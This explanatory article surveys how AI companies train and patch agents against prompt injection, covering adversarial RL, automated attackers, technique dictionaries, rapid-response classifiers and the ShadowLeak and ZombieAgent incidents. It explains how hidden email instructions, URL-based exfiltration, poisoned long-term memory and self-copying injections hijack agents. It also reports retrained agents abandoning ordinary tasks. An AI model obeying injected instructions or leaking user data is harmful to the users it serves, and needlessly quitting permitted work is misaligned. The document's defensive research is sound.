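Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, rewarding it for refusing to follow instructions injected into simulated web pages, even when they sound urgent or official. Anthropic doesn't mention a reward for completing the user's task and gives no figures for utility.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5, and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5, the same rate as against the older Sonnet 4. Opus 4.5 is also larger than the other three models, so its lower rate can't be attributed to adversarial training alone.

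As with Gemini, defences outside the model made a large difference. Anthropic's improved classifiers, and the product's response when they flag something, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic says even a rate of about 1% leaves a meaningful risk.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the reinforcement learning it already used to train GPT-5.6's general abilities and safety. It had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the research paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement.

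OpenAI tested whether training GPT-5.6 on weaker attacks would also help it resist stronger ones. It took a set of GPT-Red's attacks, ran each several times against a defender, and ranked them by how often they worked. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and OpenAI saved the stronger half for testing. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.

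During training, the share of these held-out attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test, so it had learned more than the wording of its training examples. On the lowest-scoring test, nearly half of the attacks still appeared to work, though OpenAI says that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

The largest improvement was against forged reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These attacks tested a known weakness, since they came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to specialise in them. OpenAI's own attackers produced five of the six sets of direct injections in that comparison. The sixth, TensorTrust, came from an online game in which people try to steal each other's passwords.

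OpenAI also let GPT-Red write new attacks against each model in its copy of the 2025 contest. Their success rate fell with every model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.

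The same model can have a failure rate of 0.05% or nearly 50%, depending on which attacks are counted. The 0.05% figure is an average over every attack GPT-Red tried, while the figure of nearly 50% comes from attacks that OpenAI selected partly because they had worked before. Neither figure predicts how well a customer's agent would resist an outside attacker, particularly one whose methods differ from GPT-Red's. Outside attackers have since had considerably more success.

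OpenAI says it checked for over-refusal with tasks designed to provoke it, and that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, but it published no figures for those checks. The omission is serious because SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on *AgentDojo* came with a benign utility of 6.2%. OpenAI clearly knows how to measure over-refusal, since Guo and colleagues had reported detailed scores for GPT-5-Mini a few months earlier.

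The published results also compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red. To isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-5.6, one with the attacks and one without, which would be very expensive. OpenAI has come closest to isolating the effect in its small experiment with live and frozen attackers.

The results described above for newer models are mixed. Human contestants rarely broke GPT-6.1 Terra, but Yin and colleagues' small attacker broke GPT-6 Luna in nearly half of cases, and forged conversation turns usually worked against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

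### What retraining costs, and how often it is practical

Training can require little computation. SecAlign needed four A100 graphics processors for a small model, because it adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's weights. Searching for attacks requires more. Chen and colleagues report that SecPO took 18 hours on 16 newer H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours, for a model with eight billion parameters. A team can avoid most of this computation by training on the attacks that Chen and colleagues have released. In their tests, training on this fixed set cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5 without a new search.

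At those prices, a company that runs its own small open model could retrain it every week if it had new attacks to train on. Testing would probably limit how often it could release a new version, since each one could have a fault like SecAlign's empty replies. Meta-SecAlign partly addresses this by keeping its changes to the model in a separate set of weights, whose strength developers can adjust after training. If a new version is too cautious, they can trade some security for utility without retraining.

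For the largest models, training the attacker can take a lot of computing power. GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a production model, although OpenAI can reuse it. Google and OpenAI both limit the extra computing by adding attacks to training they had already planned, so a lasting fix has to wait for the next model's release. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in a little over half a year, so the fix for an attack found just after one model's training ended might take a month or two to arrive. A business that builds its agent on another company's closed model generally has to wait for that company to release the fix.

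## Why a larger set of attacks can produce a weaker defence

In their PIPETTE study of November 2026, He and colleagues found that training a model on the output of an attacker that breaks more tasks does not always leave the model with fewer weaknesses. This matters because retraining is slow, so companies want each round to fix as many weaknesses as possible. The obvious approach is to train on more attacks, on the assumption that an attacker that breaks more tasks exposes more weaknesses.

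### PISmith against RL-Hammer

The study compares two published tools that train an attacker with GRPO. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains the attacker against an easy target and a robust one together and gives partial credit for breaking only one of them. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) amplifies the learning signal from rare successes by up to about five times and rewards the attacker for staying unpredictable while most of its attacks fail.

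He et al. ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks and kept every attack that worked at any point in training. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set and tested both copies on 40 *AgentDojo* tasks with three attacks that neither set contained. These were the tree and genetic searches described earlier and ChatInject, a static attack that forges the markers separating the parts of a conversation. Each model's score was its worst result against the three attacks.

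They repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
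| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. The Llama rows also provide little evidence about the effect of size, because the two sets were nearly equal there (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer). Most of the evidence that the larger set produced a weaker defence comes from the first row. If the two models in that row were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight tasks or more would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

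The 40 tasks are also unusual because static attacks had already broken them on an undefended Qwen3-4B. Running both searches on all 420 available tasks could have taken 209,160 agent runs per model, so He and colleagues used only this subset. Zorz rightly calls the result a stress test on known weak spots. The 47.5% figure (19 out of 40) does not estimate how often attacks would hijack the model in general.

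Part of the gap may also arise because the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on RL-Hammer's attacks gets less done, which gives it fewer chances to obey an attacker. With no attack present, it completed 53 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the PISmith copy completed 59.

In the study, using two-thirds more attacks did not consistently improve the defence, which is good reason to doubt that more attacks guarantee a better one. The study is much weaker evidence that extra attacks do harm. Size can't be the whole problem, because the largest set, 8,299 attacks from PIPETTE's own attacker, produced the best defence.

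A larger set could still do harm by crowding out useful examples. PIPETTE's defender trains for 200 steps on 12 tasks at a time, and a quarter of those tasks contain no attack, so its training includes at most 1,800 attacks. If 95% of a set repeats one technique, about 1,710 of those attacks will use it, however many the company has collected.

### How an attacker gets stuck

He et al. attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on one successful technique and repeats it in many wordings. The usual reward encourages this because a successful attack gets the same reward whether its technique is old or new, and new techniques usually fail.

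Strong defences make the problem worse because few attacks succeed against them. Yin and colleagues describe how an attacker with very few successes copies the particular features of those successes. Its attacks become more alike, so it is less likely to find others that work, and eventually it stops exploring.

PISmith counters this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level. It is largest when nearly every attack fails and shrinks to a small base value once enough succeed. He et al. object that this reduces the pressure to explore just when the attacker has found its first reliable technique. The design makes sense for PISmith's original purpose of testing defences, because one working technique is enough to show that a defence fails, but a set of attacks for training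 needs many techniques.

Wen and colleagues, who developed RL-Hammer, tried rewarding attackers directly for varying their injections, either in wording or in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. By these measures, the injections became more varied. Overlap in wording fell from 0.56 to 0.02 in one run, and similarity between embeddings fell from 0.65 to 0.36 in another, while the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

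But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same technique throughout. The first attacker had varied its capital letters and phrasing, and the second had put irrelevant questions in front of an unchanged injection. The questions also made a language model wrongly lower its similarity score for the attacks from 0.96 to 0.01.

Text similarity is a poor guide to whether two injections work the same way, because much of an injection's text is unrelated to how it works. Two attacks that use the same trick may look different because they name different accounts and documents. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which covers multi-turn jailbreaks, likewise found that the attacker's goal distorts embedding distance.

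A variety reward can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding one improved an attacker's results on unfamiliar kinds of task in one setup, but slightly worsened its results on familiar ones. In the setup that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

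### PIPETTE's dictionary of techniques

PIPETTE rewards an attacker for working in a new way, which requires some record of the ways already found. He and colleagues build that record from the attacks themselves:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and identifies the techniques in it. For each one, it writes a short explanation of how the text diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
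2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 components that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations, using as few components as possible for each.
4. A language model gives every component a name and a description, and software merges any that are nearly identical. One component covers attacks that pretend the user's task is finished and then issue new instructions. Another covers attacks that disguise the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.
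5. When a new attack arrives, the software finds the components that best match it. A larger language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack.

Step 3 is called sparse dictionary learning. It minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where X holds the explanations, D holds the components (the dictionary) and Γ records how much of each component goes into each explanation. The first term measures how badly the components reproduce the explanations. The second penalises using many components at once, and α sets the size of that penalty.

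The rating from step 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score (ES). The attacker's extra reward is:

coverage reward = Φₐ(τ′) × (1 − ES)

As before, Φₐ(τ′) is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack earns no extra reward if the dictionary explains it completely, and 0.75 if its score is 0.25. A failed attack earns none, however strange it is, so the attacker can't collect the extra reward with nonsense. The attacker still gets its ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the extra one.

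PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding only attacks that the old version explained poorly. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one technique missing from it and keep repeating that technique. If PIPETTE discarded old entries, the attacker could return to techniques it had already used.

The dictionary also let He and colleagues check whether the older tools had suffered mode collapse. They built dictionaries from each tool's attacks and measured how well these explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rebuilds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the mode collapse explanation, but PIPETTE's attacker had an advantage because it had trained on a reward derived from the same score. The researchers also have not checked the grader's ratings against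 human judgement, and they say that low coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defences.

The retraining results are more persuasive. Across the same two models and two training methods as in the table above, retraining on PIPETTE's attacks left between one and eight of the 40 tasks open to hijacking, fewer in every setup than retraining on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. In the reinforcement learning test on Qwen3-4B, eight tasks remained open with PIPETTE, compared with 11 with RL-Hammer and 19 with PISmith.

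### Keeping the agent from quitting

An agent trained on a better attack set can still learn to abandon its tasks. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. This drop makes its low hijack rate, six to eight tasks out of 40, weaker evidence of a successful defence.

Reinforcement learning did less damage in most cases, but Llama still fell to between 26% and 30%, even though He and colleagues rewarded the agent only when it resisted the attack and finished the task. They suspect that giving each run a single score caused this, since quitting and obeying the attacker both earn zero.

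PIPETTE's defender training also teaches the agent to check, in its reasoning before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every action it plans serves something the user asked for. A judge model rewards the agent for making these checks. The agent learns the format from 384 examples written by the undefended model, so the training doesn't depend on a stronger model.

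The second addition scores individual tokens, as SecOPD does, but with a different comparison. During training, the developers know exactly which text is the injection, so they can show the model the same situation with either of two notes attached. One note quotes the injection and tells the model to ignore it. The other quotes it and tells the model to obey. Each token in the agent's actual response then gets the score:

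log(probability with the "ignore" note / probability with the "obey" note)

Suppose the agent produces a token that begins a bank transfer the attacker wanted. If the token has a probability of 2% with the first note and 60% with the second, its score is ln(0.02/0.60) ≈ −3.4, and training discourages it. A token that opens a document the user needs might have probabilities of 60% and 20%, which gives a score of about 1.1. PIPETTE uses two notes because any note changes the form of the prompt, and comparing two similar ones largely cancels that effect. It also limits the size of these scores so that they adjust the reward for the whole run without overwhelming it.

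He and colleagues added these parts one at a time, training Qwen3-4B on the same attacks and testing it with ChatInject:

| Training | Attack success rate (ASR) | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

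Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement in security. The two checks raised utility under attack by another 11 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole-run reward had. Token scores raised benign utility by about four percentage points, which is only four tasks out of 97. On Llama, the complete method reached 41.2% benign utility, compared with 35.1% for the whole-run reward alone, so the benefit may be real, but the evidence is weak.

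### How well PIPETTE holds up

Static attacks rarely succeed against the trained agents. Across five static attacks on *AgentDojo*, the average ASR was 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and 0.43% for Llama, compared with 33.3% and 13.5% with no defence. But older training methods did almost as well on that test. Meta-SecAlign averaged 0.81% on Llama, and on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD averaged 0.52% and PIPETTE 0.48%.

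The differences appear when an attacker can revise its attempts, about 250 times per task, on the same 40 weak spots:

| Model and defence | ASR, tree search | ASR, genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
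| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to follow the instruction hierarchy, so the last two rows show that this training left much room for improvement.

The drop from 92.5% to 10% is far too large to be explained by a small sample. The comparisons with Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are less conclusive, because He and colleagues used the developers' released versions, which were trained on different attacks. The adaptive attacks came from a model with only four billion parameters, using prompts not adapted to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker, or one trained specifically against the hardened agent, might succeed much more often. Although the test tasks were new, the training tasks came from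 a benchmark that extends *AgentDojo* and shares some of its tools and attack goals.

PIPETTE also runs only one round, attacking the original model and then retraining it, so it will miss any weakness that the retraining introduces. He et al. leave further rounds to future work and warn that an attacker starting again from the original model might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to learn anything.

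### Training against many defenders

Another way to keep an attacker from repeating itself is to train it against several defenders. In OpenAI's early experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of techniques. When they added more defenders, particularly ones that resisted different types of attack, no single technique beat them all, so the attacker had to look for each model's own weaknesses.

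To demonstrate this, OpenAI's researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks worked on only some of the defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. The experiment doesn't show how many techniques the attacker used against any one defender. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks is that the researchers read them and found them diverse. They haven't published a count of its techniques, or a test of whether a model becomes more robust when it trains against an attacker that was itself trained against many defenders.

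Retraining the defender during the attack should also help, because the attacker has to find new attacks once the defender resists the old ones. *Active Attacks* (2025) used this approach to find prompts that elicit insults and other harmful content. Compared with the best earlier method, it raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28% with only 6% more computation.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), however, trained both sides with GRPO and reports that the attacks still tended to become less varied, which could leave the defender open to unfamiliar ones. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but by the 24th round the attacks were about as narrow as those from runs without updates. Both experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's and mostly concerned jailbreaks, but they suggest that training against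 a single defender may not keep attacks varied, even if that defender is updated.

A team without a collection of robust models could vary its attacks with fewer resources by training attackers from different random seeds. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer settled on different techniques when they changed the seed. One attacker wrote polite prompts, for example, while another wrote commanding ones. Several short runs might therefore produce more variety than one long run, although nobody has compared the two using equal compute.

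### Counting techniques

A company that reports how many attacks it trained on should also report how many techniques they represent. Even that number can flatter a lopsided set. Suppose 910 out of 1,000 attacks use one technique and nine others account for ten attacks each. The set contains ten techniques, but a model training on it will mostly see one. Ecologists have a measure for the same problem with species. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use technique i, then:

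effective number of techniques = 1 / Σpᵢ²

For this set, the answer is 1/(0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.2. If each technique accounted for 100 attacks, it would be 10. A company can correct the imbalance by drawing training examples evenly across techniques, without finding new attacks.

The team should also plot the number of distinct techniques found so far against the computing power used. In a hypothetical run, the team might find 12 techniques in the first 100 GPU-hours, three more in the next 100 and none in the third 100, while recording 2,000 more successful attacks each time. The third 100 hours would look as productive as the first if the team counted only attacks, but they would be wasted because they added no new techniques. The team should have changed the seed, the defender or the reward after 200 hours.

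Both checks depend on the labels. *CoFiBreak* counts successful techniques from a fixed list and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many as the strongest rival method. It can't add new kinds of attack to the list during training. A dictionary that the software rebuilds can grow, but its language model grader may be wrong. The attacker will also learn to exploit whatever measure it trains on, so the team should judge the results with a different one. Someone should also read a sample of the attacks labelled as different, as Wen and colleagues did when they found the irrelevant questions.

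## Responding to a new attack, from the first hours to the next model

A retrained model can take weeks or months to reach users, even when the company has chosen its training attacks well. Until then, the company has to rely on quicker fixes. The fastest are changes to settings, which engineers can make within hours.

Google uses all the steps in this table to protect Gemini in its office software. Gavish explains what Google's engineers change at each step but not how long each step takes, so the times given are rough estimates.

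| Fix | Time to ship | What it stops | What it can break | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked pattern or configuration rule | Hours | One wording, or one route to the harm | Legitimate messages, links and tool calls that match | Patterns: once a slower fix works without them. Limits on actions: perhaps never |
| Changed system instructions | Hours to days | Attacks whose goal the instructions describe | Legitimate requests that resemble that goal | When a new model no longer needs them |
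| Retrained classifier | Days | Rewordings and close variants | Ordinary content that looks hostile | When a better version is ready |
| Retrained model | Weeks to months | The technique, wherever the model runs | The model's willingness to finish tasks | If ordinary tasks suffer, by returning to the previous version |

### Rules and instructions

Google's central Policy Engine controls what Gemini may do in each app. Its settings cover which tools the assistant may call, which tools it may use one after another, and how to clean up web addresses that might be unsafe. A rule about sequences might, for example, stop the assistant from emailing an outsider straight after it has read a message from a stranger. Engineers can change these settings without retraining. For immediate threats, Google adds what Gavish calls "point fixes", such as a regex takedown. A regex, or regular expression, is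 a pattern that ordinary software looks for in text, such as a certain phrase followed by any web address.

A blocked pattern is the easiest fix to get around, whereas a rule about actions applies however the attacker words the text. In the invented example of a calendar invitation that made an assistant share a private document, a blocked pattern would stop that invitation but not a reworded one. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant shares anything outside the company would stop both, but it would also interrupt everyone who shares documents with clients.

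Gavish doesn't say when Google removes a point fix. A sensible policy would give each blocked pattern an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify renewing it. Old patterns keep blocking legitimate text, and they can hide that the model is still vulnerable to the attack. A limit on actions should stay in place longer, since it may also stop attacks that nobody has found yet.

Some of Google's defences are language models that follow written instructions. When a new attack appears, engineers rewrite those instructions and test them on generated variants of the attack. A few sentences can make a large difference, as the warning about private information did in Google's tests of Gemini.

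But a warning like that addresses only one goal and suits the model engineers wrote it for. Whenever the model changes, the company should test the new model with and without the extra text and delete whatever no longer helps.

### Learning to block an attack from one example

Retraining a classifier takes more work, and with a new attack the company may have only one example to train on. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one example is enough to block a new type of jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest jailbreak defences within hours of release. The paper examined how quickly a company could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing it, rather than how to build a defence that nobody could break.

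In their method, jailbreak proliferation, a language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes new jailbreaks that use the same strategy to request other things. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. Unlike automated red teaming, which is used to find new techniques, proliferation deliberately stays close to a known one.

To measure the results, they built RapidResponseBench from six jailbreak strategies, including gradual persuasion over several turns and requests written in code. For each strategy, they used 100 harmful requests to produce example attacks for the defence, another 100 to test it against the same strategy, and a third 100 to test it against an unseen variant, such as a different code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens the user's message. The researchers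 also counted how often each system refused ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

They compared five defences, three of which match the quick steps on the ladder:

- **Blocked patterns.** A language model wrote a regex for each attack and variant, and revised it if it missed the attack or caught a harmless request.
- **Changed instructions.** A language model wrote a reminder to add to the end of suspicious prompts.
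- **A retrained classifier.** The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests.

The other two defences showed the classifier the five most similar known attacks, or trained a much simpler classifier on embeddings.

The retrained classifier did best. Given one example of each attack strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on those strategies and 93.6% on unseen variants. It also caused the smallest increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The regexes reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against unseen variants. The added reminders were less effective overall, though they sometimes worked better on unseen variants than on familiar attacks.

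Most of the classifier's advantage came from the generated variants. When it trained on the single examples repeated many times, 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. The same increase only halved the success rate against the regexes. Using the most capable model to write the variants, instead of the least capable, cut the success rate against the classifier by about 40%, though the classifier did not improve steadily with each increase in model capability.

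The training was also a small job. The researchers trained the classifier with one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts and adjusted only a small set of added weights. A company would probably spend more time detecting the attack and testing the new classifier than training it.

The low refusal rate is less certain than the drop in successful attacks. Peng and colleagues used WildChat both to train the classifier and to measure refusals, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have partly learned what WildChat requests look like. Some generated variants were harmless. For example, one that was meant to be about making a bomb was instead about building a community warning device from household items. A classifier that learns to block such requests will annoy legitimate users.

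The researchers had also fixed the unseen variants in advance, so no attacker revised an attack after trying it against the new classifier. In Google's later tests of Gemini 2.5, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than replayed ones. The PIPETTE study also suggests that a thousand variants of one technique may not replace examples of a second. Google now retrains its classifiers on generated variants of prompt injections, but it has published no success rates for them.

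Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response only for threats where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers before doing any damage. If one answer could cause a catastrophe, a company can't wait for an attack to succeed and then learn from it. Many prompt injections pose the same problem, because fooling an agent once can be enough to make it send money to a thief.

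### The price of a cautious classifier

While a company develops a better classifier, it can set the existing one to block doubtful cases as well as clear ones. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.1, whose cyber capabilities had increased. It chose "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks while it worked to make them more robust and accurate, and said they would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.

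These classifiers deal with misuse by the user, not injected text, but the trade-off is the same. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, safety classifiers triggered at a rate of 42% on the FrontierBench benchmark before Opus 5, and 5% with it. Anthropic's measures of resistance to attack hardly changed, which suggests that a more accurate classifier can remove most false alarms without giving up much protection.

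A wide margin therefore makes sense as a temporary measure, and the company should narrow it as soon as the classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably. Until then, exemptions can reduce the disruption for the people the margin affects most. Anthropic offers one through a verification programme for cyber work.

### The Atlas update

On 22 December 2025, about two months after the Atlas browser launched, OpenAI announced an update to its agent. OpenAI's own automated attacker, the one behind the resignation letter, had found a new class of prompt injections against the agent. The company trained a new version, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and rolled it out to every Atlas user. So a company can sometimes retrain the agent in one product without waiting for its next flagship model.

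The same update strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says the record of a successful attack often reveals weaknesses in its monitoring, in the safety instructions it gives the agent, or elsewhere in the system. It also says it can imitate techniques it sees real attackers using and put them through the same process.

The case shows that OpenAI can complete the whole cycle. However, OpenAI hasn't said when its attacker found the new class or exactly when the update shipped, so outsiders can't work out how long the response took. It also hasn't published attack success rates from before and after the update, so they can't tell how well it worked.

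A company that ships a retrained model should leave its interim fixes running at first. If the new model abandons ordinary tasks, the company may have to return to the old one, which still has the original weakness. Once the new model has proved reliable, engineers can remove the interim fixes one at a time.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

When an outsider finds the attack, the company doesn't control the timing. The security firm Radware found two related attacks on ChatGPT in 2025, and the second got around restrictions meant to prevent this kind of theft.

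| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI fixes it |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI tells Radware about the fix |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware publishes its findings |
| September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI releases a fix |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes its findings |

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search the web and, with permission, the user's email. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. When the user later asked for help with their inbox, the agent read the instructions, collected private details from other emails, and added them to the end of a web address that the attacker controlled. Opening that address sent the details to the attacker. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), the plainest version of the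 attack worked about half the time in tests, and a more carefully disguised version worked considerably more often.

The agent opened the address from OpenAI's own servers, so the user's employer had no suspicious traffic to detect or block. Only OpenAI could add a rule to stop the attack. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the fix to early August, about seven weeks after the date Radware (2025) gives for its report.

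eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that after ShadowLeak, ChatGPT would no longer add information to a web address. ZombieAgent got around this restriction by having the attacker supply a set of finished addresses, one for each letter and digit, which the agent opened in the order that spelled out the stolen data. The restriction blocked the way ShadowLeak built its links, but an agent can also leak information through its choice of which links to open.

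SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that ZombieAgent also got around a restriction that normally kept ChatGPT from using its long-term memory in the same chat as connected apps such as Gmail. A malicious file could plant rules in that memory that made the agent read the memory first, carry out the attacker's instructions, and only then answer the user. These rules let the attack continue in later conversations. Radware (2026) describes ZombieAgent as a flaw in OpenAI's guardrails against prompt injection.

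Radware reported ZombieAgent within two months of the first fix, and OpenAI took 11 to 15 weeks to release the second fix. These delays are much longer than the hours a configuration change should take. Neither company has explained them. Evidence that criminals were using the attacks would have made a fix more urgent, but none has emerged.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a broader rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an independent index of the public web. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it contains is unlikely to carry a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, the agent must look for another source or warn the user and get approval before opening it.

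OpenAI had considered allowing only well-known websites but found two problems. A trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. Radware cites an earlier attack, EchoLeak, that sent private data through a Microsoft Teams address allowed by an organisation's list of safe sites. A strict list also produces many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

The new rule has its own drawbacks. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's help pages. The rule covers only data that leaks through the address itself. A public page can still contain hostile instructions, so the agent has to resist them.

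### Counting the attacks that get through

A company can estimate what a delay costs by adding up the successful attacks at each stage of the response:

successful attacks = attempts per day × Σ (success rate × days at that rate)

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and 10% succeed. A retrained model that stops the attack will be ready after 45 days. With no interim fix, 1,000 × 0.10 × 45 = 4,500 attacks succeed. Now suppose that a rule takes effect after day 1 and cuts the success rate to 3%, and that a retrained classifier cuts it to 1% after day 7:

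| Period | Success rate | Days | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no fix | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Days 2 to 7, with the rule | 3% | 6 | 180 |
| Days 8 to 45, with the classifier too | 1% | 38 | 380 |
| **Total** | | **45** | **660** |

The two interim fixes prevent 85% of the successful attacks. If the company shipped the rule but never retrained the classifier, 1,420 attacks would succeed. In this example, shipping the rule one day late lets 70 more attacks succeed, as many as the company would prevent by finishing the new model a week early.

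Delays before the response begins can let far more attacks succeed. At these invented rates, an attack that had been running unnoticed for 30 days would already have succeeded 3,000 times. If the company took seven weeks to ship its first fix, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, 4,900 attacks would succeed in that time.

The figures in the table also hold only if attackers don't adapt. Suppose that on day 20 one of them finds a variant like ZombieAgent that gets past both interim fixes, and the company needs a week to retrain the classifier again. The success rate goes back to 10% for that week, which adds 630 successes and nearly doubles the total, to 1,290.

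The company should weigh these prevented attacks against the false alarms. After day 7, the classifier prevents 20 successful attacks a day that the rule alone would miss. If the assistant also reads a million harmless emails a day and the classifier blocks 0.2% of them, it interrupts legitimate work 2,000 times a day, or 100 times for each attack it prevents. That might be reasonable if the attack empties bank accounts, but not if it only adds an irrelevant sentence to a summary.

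### Injections that copy themselves

The calculation also assumes a steady number of attempts, which would be wrong for an attack that spreads by itself. OpenAI's post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* (25 September 2026) describes injections that make an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an email, file or message that another agent might read. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI had found the first on 27 June and had seen no effects outside simulated tools.

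In OpenAI's simplest example, instructions in an email led an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, so the recipient received the same instructions. In another, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. OpenAI's examples show one agent copying an injection, but not a chain of agents infecting each other.

ZombieAgent could also spread, but with more help from the attacker. The hijacked agent collected email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker then sent the malicious email to those addresses.

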